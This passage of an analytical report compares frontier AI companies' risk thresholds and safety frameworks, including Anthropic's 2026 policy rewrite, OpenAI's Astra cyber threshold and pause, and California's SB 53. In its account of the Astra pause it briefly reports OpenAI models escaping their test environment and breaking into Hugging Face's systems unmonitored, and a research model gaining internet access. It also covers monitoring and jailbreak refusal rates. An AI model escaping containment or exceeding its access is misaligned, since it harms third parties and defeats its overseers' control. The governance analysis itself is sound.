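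METR describes the purpose of all these policies as keeping risks at "an acceptable level". In the March 2025 version of its comparison, METR noted that there was no consensus on how to determine that level.

### Four companies' limits

The table shows five of the limits, as they stood at the end of 2025.

| Limit | When a model or risk reaches it | Kind | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: severe harm | Thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Harm | OpenAI may track the capabilities that could cause it |
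| OpenAI: Critical self-improvement | The model is a superhuman research scientist, or makes AI progress five times faster than in 2024 for several months | Capability | OpenAI halts development until it has specified good enough safeguards |
| Google DeepMind: first weapons level | The model helps attackers with low to medium resources, adding expected harm "at severe scale" | Capability, defined by uplift and expected harm | Google DeepMind strengthens security and safeguards |
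| Meta: critical risk | The model would "uniquely enable" a scenario that could lead to a listed catastrophe | Capability, tied to a harm | Meta stops development if it cannot reduce the risk |
| xAI: malicious use | More than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism | Harm | xAI "may" temporarily shut down a system if the risks are "material and unjustifiable" |

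Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI closely tracks a capability only if it could plausibly cause severe harm, as the framework defines it. The harm must also be measurable through tests, impossible to cause with the tools of 2021, and either immediate or irreparable. The three areas that qualify are biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI removed persuasion from the list in 2025 because it did not fit the criteria. An attack that killed or gravely injured 500 people would not count as severe unless it also did enormous economic damage, although OpenAI has other policies for smaller harms.

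Each tracked area has two capability thresholds. A model at the High level needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before OpenAI deploys it, and a model at the Critical level needs them during development too. An internal advisory group recommends whether the safeguards are sufficient, and the company's leaders decide. OpenAI therefore uses the harm figure to choose which dangers to look at, but its decision to release a model depends on what "sufficiently" means. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticizes the framework for leaving it "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice".

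OpenAI's self-improvement threshold contains one of the few numbers attached to a capability. OpenAI gives four weeks as an example of the faster pace for one model generation, such as the step from o1 to o3, which implies about twenty weeks at the 2024 rate. It worries that progress this fast would outpace its ability to find and reduce new risks, including losing control of the system itself. The number measures the speed of research, not the chance of a disaster. It would also give a late warning, because a company that waited three months to confirm the pace would already have gone through about three generations. OpenAI accepts that this is a lagging indicator and pairs it with an earlier one, a "superhuman research-scientist agent", but attaches no number to that.

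Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. To set them, it identifies the main ways a model could lead to severe harm, then the minimum set of capabilities a model would need to do so. The levels fall into three groups: misuse, AI research and misalignment. The weapons level refers to expected harm at "severe scale", so it comes closer to a risk threshold than most capability thresholds do. But Google DeepMind gives no figure for the probability or the damage, and an assessor would have to decide what "severe scale" means.

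Meta works in the opposite direction. It starts with outcomes it wants to prevent, describes scenarios that could produce each one, and gives examples of abilities that would make each scenario possible. One outcome is the automated takeover of a large, well-protected corporate network. The scenario is a chain of steps, from breaking in to stealing data or demanding a ransom, and an enabling ability is solving complex hacking challenges as reliably as a professional. This lets outsiders question each link between a test result and a harm, which they cannot do when a framework contains only the threshold. However, the outcomes have no common scale. Another is "widespread economic damage" from fraud and scams, for which Meta gives no amount.

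xAI does give a sum, and it is much lower than OpenAI's. "Thousands" of casualties is at least twenty times 100 deaths, and "hundreds of billions" is at least two hundred times $1 billion. The two companies also weigh lives and money differently. OpenAI's figures put roughly $100 million of damage beside each casualty, and xAI's put $10 million beside each death. For loss of control, xAI sets no tolerance at all, according to Stelling and colleagues.

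### Limits that depend on competitors

Several frameworks contain marginal-risk clauses, under which a company may relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a similarly dangerous model with weaker ones. OpenAI would do so only if it had rigorously confirmed the competitor's release and judged that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It would also have to announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's. Anthropic justifies such clauses in its 2025 policy by arguing that once another developer has created the danger, Anthropic would add little to it. Google DeepMind added a similar provision in 2025, and Meta's word "uniquely" may have a similar effect, since a model that only matches one already available enables nothing unique. According to Stelling and colleagues, the Frontier Model Forum defends these clauses on the grounds that fixed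 thresholds could put careful developers at a disadvantage when competitors go ahead with weaker safeguards. The objection is that if one company lowers its standards, others may follow, so the least careful developer influences how much risk everyone accepts. OpenAI's promise to stay stricter than its competitor slows this decline but does not stop it, because the competitor's standards can keep falling.

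### SaferAI's yardstick

The fullest assessment of the frameworks is SaferAI's study from December 2025. Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve documents on 65 weighted criteria in four equally weighted groups: risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and governance. They based the criteria on a 2025 paper by Campos and others, which adapts practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Siméon Campos is also a co-author of the SaferAI study.

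Under this yardstick, a company first sets a risk tolerance, which is the most risk it will accept, expressed as the probability and severity of a harm. It then translates the tolerance into key risk indicators, which measure how dangerous a model is, and key control indicators, which measure how well the safeguards work. When a model reaches a certain level on the first, the safeguards must reach a certain level on the second, or the company pauses. The company must also use a risk model to show that following this rule will keep it within its tolerance.

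In the invented example from the first section, the unprotected model created a 2% yearly chance of an attack that kills 1,000 people. Suppose the company tolerates a 0.2% chance. If the chance falls in proportion to the number of would-be attackers who get help, the safeguards must stop at least 90% of them from getting it. The company can then set a rule that if a model can guide a novice through making a pathogen, no more than 10% of attempts to get that help may succeed. An outsider could test whether the model has this ability and how often the attempts succeed, and could also trace the 10% back to the tolerance and dispute either figure.

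### The scores

For each criterion, a framework could score from 0% (no mention) to 100% (an exemplary commitment). Commitments worded as "we will" scored higher than those worded as "we may". One researcher did the initial assessment for three of the groups and another did it for governance, then two more reviewed all the scores for consistency.

| Company | Overall | Governance | Treatment | Analysis and evaluation | Identifying risks |
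|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 41% | 21% | 26% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 38% | 28% | 32% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% | 24% | 18% | 17% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | 20% | 27% | 23% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | 27% | 21% | 22% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% | 28% | 13% | 7% |
| Amazon | 18% | 21% | 23% | 16% | 11% |
| xAI | 16% | 16% | 5% | 21% | 22% |
| Nvidia | 16% | 23% | 14% | 11% | 14% |
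| Magic | 11% | 10% | 8% | 14% | 12% |
| Naver | 10% | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 12% | 5% | 7% |
| Median | 18% | 20% | 21% | 17% | 16% |

Stelling and colleagues' central finding is that no company states its risk tolerance as a severity of harm combined with a probability. They gave Meta, OpenAI and Magic 10% each on this criterion. Meta received its score for expressing a hope that the science of quantifying risks and benefits would improve. OpenAI and Magic had defined severe harm partly in numbers, but the researchers could not tell what probability of such harm OpenAI would accept.

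Companies did better on the easier task of describing, at least in words, what they will not accept. Meta scored 75% for its list of catastrophic outcomes and xAI 50% for its figures. Google DeepMind scored only 10%, because it refers to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining the terms. It also declined to set acceptance criteria for misalignment, saying its thresholds there were exploratory.

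The frameworks also mostly lack the later steps of the yardstick. Eight of the twelve companies scored 10% or less for putting numbers on their risk indicators, and many relied on phrases such as "meaningful uplift". No company scored above 10% for setting numerical standards for the safeguards on deployed models, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks, which are attempts to bypass a model's restrictions. Google DeepMind scored highest, at 50%, for explaining why its safeguards match its capability thresholds. But no company showed that the remaining risk would be below a tolerance, which would be difficult to do without first setting one.

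The companies' promises to stop look firmer in METR's count of halting conditions than they are. No company scored above 50% for a clear commitment to halt development when safeguards fall short, and eight scored 25% or less. Anthropic, for example, committed to pausing the training of more capable models but used weaker language about models it had already deployed.

A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54% overall, three times the median. It would score 75% on governance but only 39% on risk analysis and evaluation. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies could adopt risk committees and internal audits from older industries, but that some methods for setting and measuring a risk tolerance may not exist yet. If so, companies could quickly improve their oversight by learning from each other, but none could find a finished risk threshold in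 another's framework.

### How much weight the scores can bear

SaferAI scored the companies' frameworks and did not examine their conduct. A company with strong internal practices and a vague framework could score below one that makes detailed promises and breaks them. Under the criteria, companies also get credit for including a threshold, even one set too high to identify a dangerous model.

Scoring is partly subjective, since reasonable assessors could disagree about whether a passage deserves 25% or 50%. Rankings also depend on what the assessor counts. SaferAI placed Meta one point ahead of Google DeepMind, whereas AI Lab Watch, a project that rates companies' safety practices more broadly, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. SaferAI also helped write G42's framework, which came third. Stelling and colleagues disclose this and publish their reasoning for all 780 scores, so readers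 can check whether they were generous to G42, but the conflict of interest is still a reason for caution about that ranking.

The totals are low partly because Stelling and colleagues used criteria they call aspirational, which hold a young industry to standards that other industries developed over decades. A score of 18% does not mean that a company manages 18% of its risk. The central finding is more robust than the totals because it depends little on weights or fine judgements, and anyone can check it by searching the twelve documents for a maximum probability attached to a harm.

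### Why the companies avoid numbers

Most of the companies' reasons concern the state of the science. Microsoft, as quoted by METR, prefers qualitative thresholds because they offer flexibility while understanding of frontier risk is "nascent and evolving". Cohere excludes some dangers, including AI that copies itself, because it considers the methods used to study their likelihood immature. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called safety cases an "aspirational north star". It said they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each level of capability brings new complexity.

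OpenAI also relies on what it calls holistic judgement because its tests are incomplete. It treats the result of any single round of capability testing as a lower bound, since users may later find better ways to get dangerous help from the same model. A fixed pass mark could therefore give false reassurance. A company could set the mark lower to allow for this, as Berkeley's researchers recommend, but it would have to guess how much lower.

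These are good reasons not to promise a precise probability of a pandemic. They are less convincing for quantities a company can measure itself, such as how often jailbreaks get past its filters. They also don't explain why so few companies define severe harm in deaths or money, since doing so requires a value judgement but no forecast.

Numerical thresholds would also make it easier to prove that a company had broken its commitments. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that detailed commitments may expose companies to legal liability, but they see this exposure as part of the accountability that frameworks are supposed to provide. Vague wording benefits a company whatever its motive, because outsiders can rarely show that it has crossed a threshold defined by a word like "meaningful".

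### Revisions in 2025 and 2026

Some limits became less precise during 2025. Google DeepMind's earlier threshold for AI research was a model that substantially accelerated progress, for example by doubling the 2020–2024 rate. Stelling and colleagues document that the third version of its framework refers only to "historical rates". That version also has a single general cyber threshold in place of two that had numerical benchmarks.

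xAI's draft framework of February 2025 contained specific capability thresholds, which the company removed from the final version in August. In between, it released Grok 4, whose results on cyber tests exceeded the thresholds in the draft. METR still counts xAI among the nine companies with capability thresholds, and quotes a sentence about the thresholds and metrics that xAI "may utilize". The different readings show how little a simple count of thresholds can reveal. Between March and December 2025, METR's count of frameworks with conditions for halting deployment rose from eight to nine because it added xAI, while SaferAI was lowering several of xAI's scores for replacing "would" with "may".

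In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy that SaferAI had scored and explained at length why it had dropped its promise to pause unilaterally. On 28 May, OpenAI added a second document explaining how it meets new legal requirements in California and the European Union. OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework would remain the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

OpenAI's new *Frontier Governance Framework* uses a much lower harm figure. It covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in losses, in a single incident. OpenAI therefore has two definitions of very serious harm, and it wrote the stricter one for regulators. The company also says it estimates the severity and probability of harm from weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and considers both when deciding whether to accept the residual risk.

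This weakens the argument that probabilities are too uncertain to use, at least for OpenAI, which now has the two components of a risk threshold. But the passage on accepting risk sets no maximum. It relies on capability tiers, safety margins and another "holistic judgment". In doubtful cases OpenAI has been cautious, treating models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule out that they had. The company then decides whether a model is within "acceptable levels" and documents its reasons, but it does not have to say in advance what level is acceptable.

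In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was also rewriting its Preparedness Framework, after concluding that its Astra model might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Most of the framework dated from December 2023 and no longer fitted the systems the company was building, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

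## What Anthropic and OpenAI did with their thresholds in 2026

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI, the two companies that scored highest in SaferAI's assessment, each announced that it had reached one of the most serious thresholds in its safety framework. By then, Anthropic had withdrawn its promise to pause whenever its safeguards fell short. OpenAI paused part of its work on a model called Astra, strengthened the safeguards and then released it. These cases are the best evidence so far of how companies act when their own limits become difficult to keep.

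### Anthropic's new policy

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) contained a "public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep risks "below acceptable levels". Anthropic gave no figure for an acceptable level, but the wording implied that it would stop if it could not reduce the risk enough.

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced that policy with version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which separates the safeguards the company plans to adopt whatever its competitors do from a more ambitious set it recommends to the whole industry. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the recommendations unilaterally. Williams and Freund compare the old and new policies in detail in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the Centre for the Governance of AI's blog. The table shows the changes that matter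 most for intolerable risk.

| Subject | Version 2.2, May 2025 | Version 3.0, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Keep the risk from Anthropic's models below acceptable levels | Make the benefits of its models exceed their costs, and promote safeguards that would keep risk low across the industry |
| If safeguards fall short | Stop training or deployment (implied) | No general promise to stop |
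| Security against theft by governments | A commitment for more capable future models | A recommendation to the industry |
| AI that speeds up AI research | One threshold for a model that can replace an entry-level researcher, and a higher one for dramatic acceleration | A single threshold for dramatic acceleration |
| Effect of competitors | Anthropic may lower its safeguards if others lack equivalent ones | Anthropic adopts the stronger safeguards if others do, or if it has a clear lead |

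Some commitments are still unconditional, such as Anthropic's promise to maintain or improve its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse. Anthropic has revised its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) four times since February. The latest version, 3.4, took effect on 8 July and was still current when Anthropic last updated its policy page on 2 December.

Under version 3.4, Anthropic promises to delay development and deployment in two situations. In the first, it has or will soon have a highly capable model, and it has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. In the second, every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and Anthropic would wait until its own safeguards were at least as good. Neither promise applies if several companies are close together and one of them is careless, which is the situation Anthropic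 considers likely enough to prepare for. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases but does not commit to it.

Every three to six months, Anthropic must publish a risk report that covers the risk remaining after safeguards and explains whether the benefits justify it. The chief executive and the official responsible for the policy make the final decision. If they rely heavily on the argument that competitors' models are just as dangerous, the board and a separate trust that appoints some of its directors must also approve. Anthropic has to acknowledge a significant absolute risk even when it thinks its own contribution is small. This improves on the marginal-risk clauses in other frameworks, because a developer cannot leave the danger out of its report by choosing a convenient baseline.

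However, comparing risks with benefits sets no upper limit on risk, because a large enough benefit could justify almost any risk. The old promise at least implied that some level was too high. The reports do not set a limit either. In February Anthropic said the reports would "quantify risk", but the headings in its August *Risk Report* (2026) use words rather than numbers. For example, they describe the expected harm from known misalignment as "low" and unknown severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere as "very unlikely".

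### The company's reasons

Anthropic explained the rewrite by saying that its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous, that governments were prioritizing growth and competitiveness over safety, and that it could not meet the strictest safeguards alone.

Biology was the clearest example of this ambiguity. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests weren't enough to show that it was high. Anthropic also supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous too. Such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

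Security illustrates the problem of acting alone. The research organisation RAND has defined a standard for stopping the most capable governments from stealing a model's weights, but considers it "currently not possible" to meet. Anthropic could have defined its higher safety levels so that they were easier to meet, but thought this would undermine the spirit of the policy.

Ambiguity is the weakest of the three reasons for dropping a pause. Anthropic had already dealt with it by adopting the stronger safeguards in doubtful cases, as it did in May 2025, and could have kept doing so. The main reason is competition. If a careful company stops and the others don't, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models.

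That argument holds only if the company is more careful than its competitors and makes them safer by staying in the race. Both may be true of Anthropic, but any developer could say the same about itself, and if they all do, none of them will stop.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, defended it in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He expected the move away from "hard commitments" to upset some people, but pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy. The company had also said it might remove key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones.

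Williams and Freund confirm that the earlier promise allowed exceptions. The 2023 version allowed one only in an extreme emergency. From the second version on, a footnote let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of its thresholds without equivalent protections. The 2026 rewrite therefore removed a promise that was already conditional. It changed the default, so that Anthropic now starts from weaker safeguards and needs a reason to strengthen them, whereas before it needed a reason to weaken strong ones.

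### The case for and against the change

Williams and Freund initially disliked the new policy but came to view it more positively. They thought Anthropic was unlikely to have paused anyway, and that if it had kept the promise in its policy and then used the escape clause, it would have had an incentive to argue that its models added little risk, even if they added a lot. They also report the company's concern that the old thresholds discouraged honesty, because declaring that a model had reached one could trigger very costly safeguards or a pause. They prefer a company that is open about its constraints to one that makes promises it will not keep, and they value the risk reports, especially because they also cover models that only staff can use.

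But they also think the change makes it more likely that Anthropic will deploy models with unacceptable risks. A pause would have been a credible warning because it would have cost the company a great deal. A report that describes a high risk and then justifies the release will attract much less attention. They worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments but not the reports. Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress. They suggest it could at least have promised minimum staffing for its safety goals, or board approval for the most capable models. They add that if collective action really is the problem, the company should push harder for regulation.

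The timing also supports the critics, because Anthropic removed a limit just as it was losing the ability to show that its models were below it. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic said its newest model had not reached the lower threshold for automated research, the ability to replace an entry-level researcher. It added that confidently ruling this out was becoming increasingly difficult and relied on subjective judgements. The new policy no longer contained that threshold. Anthropic did not ignore the problem, since it had promised a sabotage risk report for each more capable model as a precaution.

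On 18 November, shortly before Anthropic's planned stock market listing, critics released a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The statement accuses Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). The organisers also cited the decision to drop the unilateral pause. The signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute. The institute also criticised Anthropic for racing toward AI that can build itself, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026). The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research organisation, counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week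 in its newsletter *AISN #86* (2026).

The signatories range from safety researchers to people who want AI to develop faster, so they probably disagree about what Anthropic should do instead. Some may want it to stop, while others may object mainly to a company presenting itself as safer than its competitors.

### The research threshold in November

The accusation about self-improving AI came eight days after Anthropic reported meeting its threshold for automated research. The threshold had changed several times that year. Under the February version, a model would reach it if it could compress two years of progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one. In April the company clarified that "progress" meant progress in what AI can do, not researchers' productivity.

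Version 3.4 explains the difference with an example. Suppose a normal year brings three times as much computing power and methods that are three times as efficient, a ninefold gain overall. Doubling the rate of progress would mean fitting two such years into one, an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Doubling the researchers' output would not necessarily achieve this, because progress also depends on computing power and other inputs.

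In the July revision, Anthropic also specified that it would not count the threshold as met if AI tools were greatly speeding up research but other factors were slowing it down, leaving the overall pace unchanged. Anthropic says the threshold is meant to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement and has been difficult to put into practice.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, the outside reviewer METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low. But METR, which had seen extensive non-public data, thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

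Five days later Anthropic filed an amended prospectus for its share sale. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes the company's statement that it had met the threshold, based on "what we expect from future models" and on its overall rate of progress. The day before, Anthropic had published a document saying that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the earlier one is about a single model and the later one is about where the company expects its research to go.

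The old policy would have required Anthropic to have adequate safeguards ready before training or deploying a model beyond such a threshold, unless it used the escape clause. The new one requires it to carry out a set of safety projects and have at least one outside expert review its risk reports. The projects include ambitious research on security, comprehensive logs of AI development and systematic tests of its models' behaviour. Anthropic has finished some of this work. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that in October, almost three months early, the company completed an automated system for finding ways around its biological weapons filters. But the policy requires a delay only if one of the two competitive conditions applies, and with OpenAI and Google so close behind, Anthropic could hardly show that it has a clear lead.

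The declaration is some evidence for Anthropic's argument about honesty. Meeting the threshold did not trigger an automatic pause, and the company announced that it had met the threshold before it was sure that any current model had. But companies also have legal reasons to disclose risks in a share-sale document, so the new policy may not fully explain the announcement. The announcement also tells outsiders less than a pause would have, because the company gave up much less by making it.

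### Astra reaches the Critical threshold

OpenAI left the promise to halt in its Preparedness Framework, and in August 2026 it had to decide how to apply that promise. OpenAI says a model reaches the Critical threshold for cybersecurity if, without human help, it can find and build working zero-day exploits, from minor to severe, for a wide range of well-protected critical systems. A zero-day exploit uses a flaw unknown to the software's makers. A model also reaches the threshold if it can "devise and execute end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks" on well-protected targets, given only a general goal.

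OpenAI must then "halt further development" until it has "specified safeguards and security controls standards that would meet a Critical standard". The company had expected to update the framework again before any of its models reached that point.

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the threshold. OpenAI had concluded this the night before, after several days of internal tests. It paused only the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, and began monitoring the model whenever it acted as an agent. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reported that OpenAI still intended to release Astra, and that this might be the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically over cyber risk.

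OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, described a broader slowdown. The company had paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. The new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitored. Staff were to pause the activity if they could not establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert was false.

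In the same announcement, OpenAI said it would "evolve" the Preparedness Framework because it needed a broader approach that covered training as well as deployment. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but the update was still only a plan. At the end of September, it was still working on a framework to codify its new practices, and it said developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

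OpenAI restarted the large training run on 28 August. Four days later, its *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra met the Critical threshold, making it the first model OpenAI had placed at that level. Astra had scored 100% on a benchmark for exploiting known flaws. In expert-led tests, it had also found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks.

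In the same document, OpenAI concluded that its safeguards were good enough for release. In tests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of prohibited requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor. Because some requests still got through, OpenAI added filters, monitoring and stricter treatment of risky accounts. It initially limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers and planned to give defenders wider access later. By November the public could use a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra.

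### A stopping point or a trigger for safeguards

There is good evidence that the limit changed OpenAI's behavior. The company delayed a valuable model, held back its largest training run and accepted a high running cost for monitoring. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the framework required OpenAI to slow development until it had the right safeguards. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that OpenAI had paused parts of its development over safety concerns for the first time. The company also acted before it was certain that the model had reached the threshold.

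But development never stopped completely, because OpenAI allowed any work that met its new controls to continue. A strict reading of "halt further development" would have required OpenAI to stop all work on Astra until it had written the new standards. OpenAI could argue that it had specified the standards by announcing the controls, or that the rule did not yet apply because it had not confirmed that Astra was at the Critical level. Under the second argument, the rule never stopped any work, because by the time OpenAI confirmed the level, it had already restarted the large run and judged the safeguards sufficient.

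It is also unclear how much of the pause was due to the threshold. Some of OpenAI's other models had recently escaped their test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Constantin reported that nobody had been monitoring the model responsible because OpenAI had underestimated what it could do. In August OpenAI cited both this incident and the finding about Astra as reasons for slowing down. In September it said it had paused training for two weeks after the incident to strengthen its infrastructure. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company stopped again from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. That pause covered both the training and the evaluation of its most capable models, and was a response to the incident rather than to a capability threshold.

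For Astra, the threshold mainly triggered safeguards, with a short and partial stop while OpenAI put them in place. This roughly follows the framework, under which the halt lasts only until the company has specified its standards. The Seoul pledge also allows a company to continue once it has reduced the risk below its threshold. Such a trigger can prevent a lot of harm if the safeguards are good.

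Outsiders cannot easily tell whether the safeguards are adequate. Under its framework, OpenAI chooses an "efficacy threshold" for each safeguard, but it reported the 91.5% refusal rate without giving the rate it had required. Astra would have passed if the required rate was 90%, but would have needed the other layers to make up the difference if it was 95%. OpenAI wrote the standards, ran most of the tests and made the final decision. The case also does not show what the company would do if it could not build adequate safeguards within a few weeks, which is when a stopping point would matter most.

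### The proposal for agreed limits

Both companies had acted alone, which Anthropic had called the main weakness of its old promise. OpenAI had already announced in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* that it would soon propose ways of "pacing the frontier" through collective action by developers and measures by governments. On 30 November its leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman suggested that AI companies agree on limits to how far their models may exceed human ability. The limits would change over time, and a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one (The Next Web, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). Altman and Brockman also said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

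OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, as a yardstick. As the model reads a passage, it gives a probability to every possible next word or word fragment. Its perplexity is the inverse of the geometric mean of the probabilities it gave to the words that actually came next. If it gave four successive words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4, the geometric mean is 1/4 (the fourth root of 1/256) and the perplexity is 4. The model is then as uncertain as if it were choosing at random between four equally likely words. Lower perplexity means better prediction, so a limit on ability would be a minimum perplexity.

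The measure is attractive because it gives a single number that anyone with access to the model can calculate on an agreed text, without experts having to judge whether help with a weapon is "meaningful". Models that predict text better also tend to be more capable in general, so the proposal resembles a compute threshold.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push companies toward more reinforcement learning.

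The last objection is serious. In a hypothetical case, two models have a perplexity of 6 on the agreed text, and one then spends months learning to break into computer networks through trial and reward. It becomes far more dangerous but may be no better at predicting ordinary text, so both would count the same under the limit. A company close to the limit would have a strong incentive to focus on this kind of training. The training that OpenAI paused in August was also reinforcement learning, so a limit on perplexity alone could shift development toward the stage that had recently caused the most concern. A company could also game the limit more simply by making its model slightly worse at predicting the agreed text without making it less capable.

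These objections are strong against perplexity as the only measure but weaker against a joint limit, which could combine several measures. A joint limit would also address the competition problem that Anthropic gave as its reason for dropping the pause. The two companies now appear to agree that a joint limit would be better than separate ones, but to disagree about what it should measure.

### The four parts in each case

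| Part of the test | Anthropic's policy, version 3.4 | OpenAI's framework, as applied to Astra | OpenAI's proposal for agreed limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm in countable units | No; for new kinds of biological or chemical weapons, an event at least as bad as COVID-19 | Yes: thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | No; it limits ability |
| Maximum probability | None; developers should argue that catastrophe will not become "significantly more likely" | None; safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk | None |
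| Period and scope | No period; Anthropic's own models, with recommendations for the industry | No period; one model at a time | No period; the models of every company that agrees |
| Decision | Publish a risk report and carry out safety projects; delay only in two competitive situations | Halt development until the company has specified standards for safeguards | Do not pass a limit without showing adequate safeguards |

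None of the three sets a maximum probability, so none is a quantified acceptable-risk level. A perplexity figure would not be one either, because analysts would still have to estimate how much more likely a catastrophe becomes when a model predicts text slightly better. That is even harder than estimating the effect of a specific ability such as finding software flaws.

The decision rules also depend on someone judging whether safeguards are good enough, which Anthropic's and OpenAI's executives currently do for their own models. Anthropic says it would probably be best for third parties to decide which safety arguments are adequate across all the relevant frontier developers. If companies agreed on joint limits, they would need something similar, because otherwise each could declare its own safeguards adequate and move on to the next limit.

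## Harm figures and acceptance criteria in American and European law

Company executives mostly decide for themselves whether their safeguards are good enough, but they now do so under legal duties. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on catastrophic risk from frontier AI, and the European Union's AI Act addresses similar risks. California's law defines how much harm counts as a catastrophe but doesn't limit how likely one may be. The EU's rules set no harm figure, but they require a company to find the risk acceptable before it goes ahead, and a regulator can intervene if it disagrees.

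### California's definition of catastrophic risk

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) has been in force since January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and most of its duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The enacted text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's model will "materially contribute" to one of two outcomes in a single incident:

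- the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people;
- more than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property.

The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaped the control of its developer or user, or acted without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft.

These conditions exclude some very large harms. A $2 billion hack in which a criminal closely directs a model would probably fall outside the definition, because the clause on cyberattacks, unlike the one on weapons, applies only when no human is meaningfully in charge. A thousand separate frauds of $2 million each would also cost $2 billion, but no single incident would come near the threshold.

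SB 53 does not define "foreseeable" or "material". In ordinary legal usage, a harm is foreseeable if a reasonable person in the developer's position could have anticipated it, and a risk is material if it is significant enough to affect a decision. In the invented example from the first section, safeguards cut the yearly chance of an attack that kills 1,000 people to 0.1%. That attack is clearly foreseeable, since the company's own analysts estimated its likelihood. It is much harder to say whether a 0.1% chance is material, because one lawyer could point to the thousand deaths and another to the 99.9% chance that no such attack happens in a given year.

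The wording does at least cover unlikely disasters. New York's bill originally required the harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's actions, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Few people would call a 0.1% or even a 2% chance probable, so that test could have excluded most of the risks that worry safety researchers.

The figures in California's SB 53 apply only to the size of the harm, not its probability. An incident that is almost certain to kill 40 people is not a catastrophic risk under the law, while a 0.1% chance of killing 60 people may be one, although the expected harm is about 40 deaths in the first case and 0.06 in the second. Other laws deal with smaller disasters, so the cut-off is defensible. SB 53 also doesn't make it illegal to create a catastrophic risk. The definition determines which risks a company has to assess and report, so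 it defines severe risk rather than intolerable risk.

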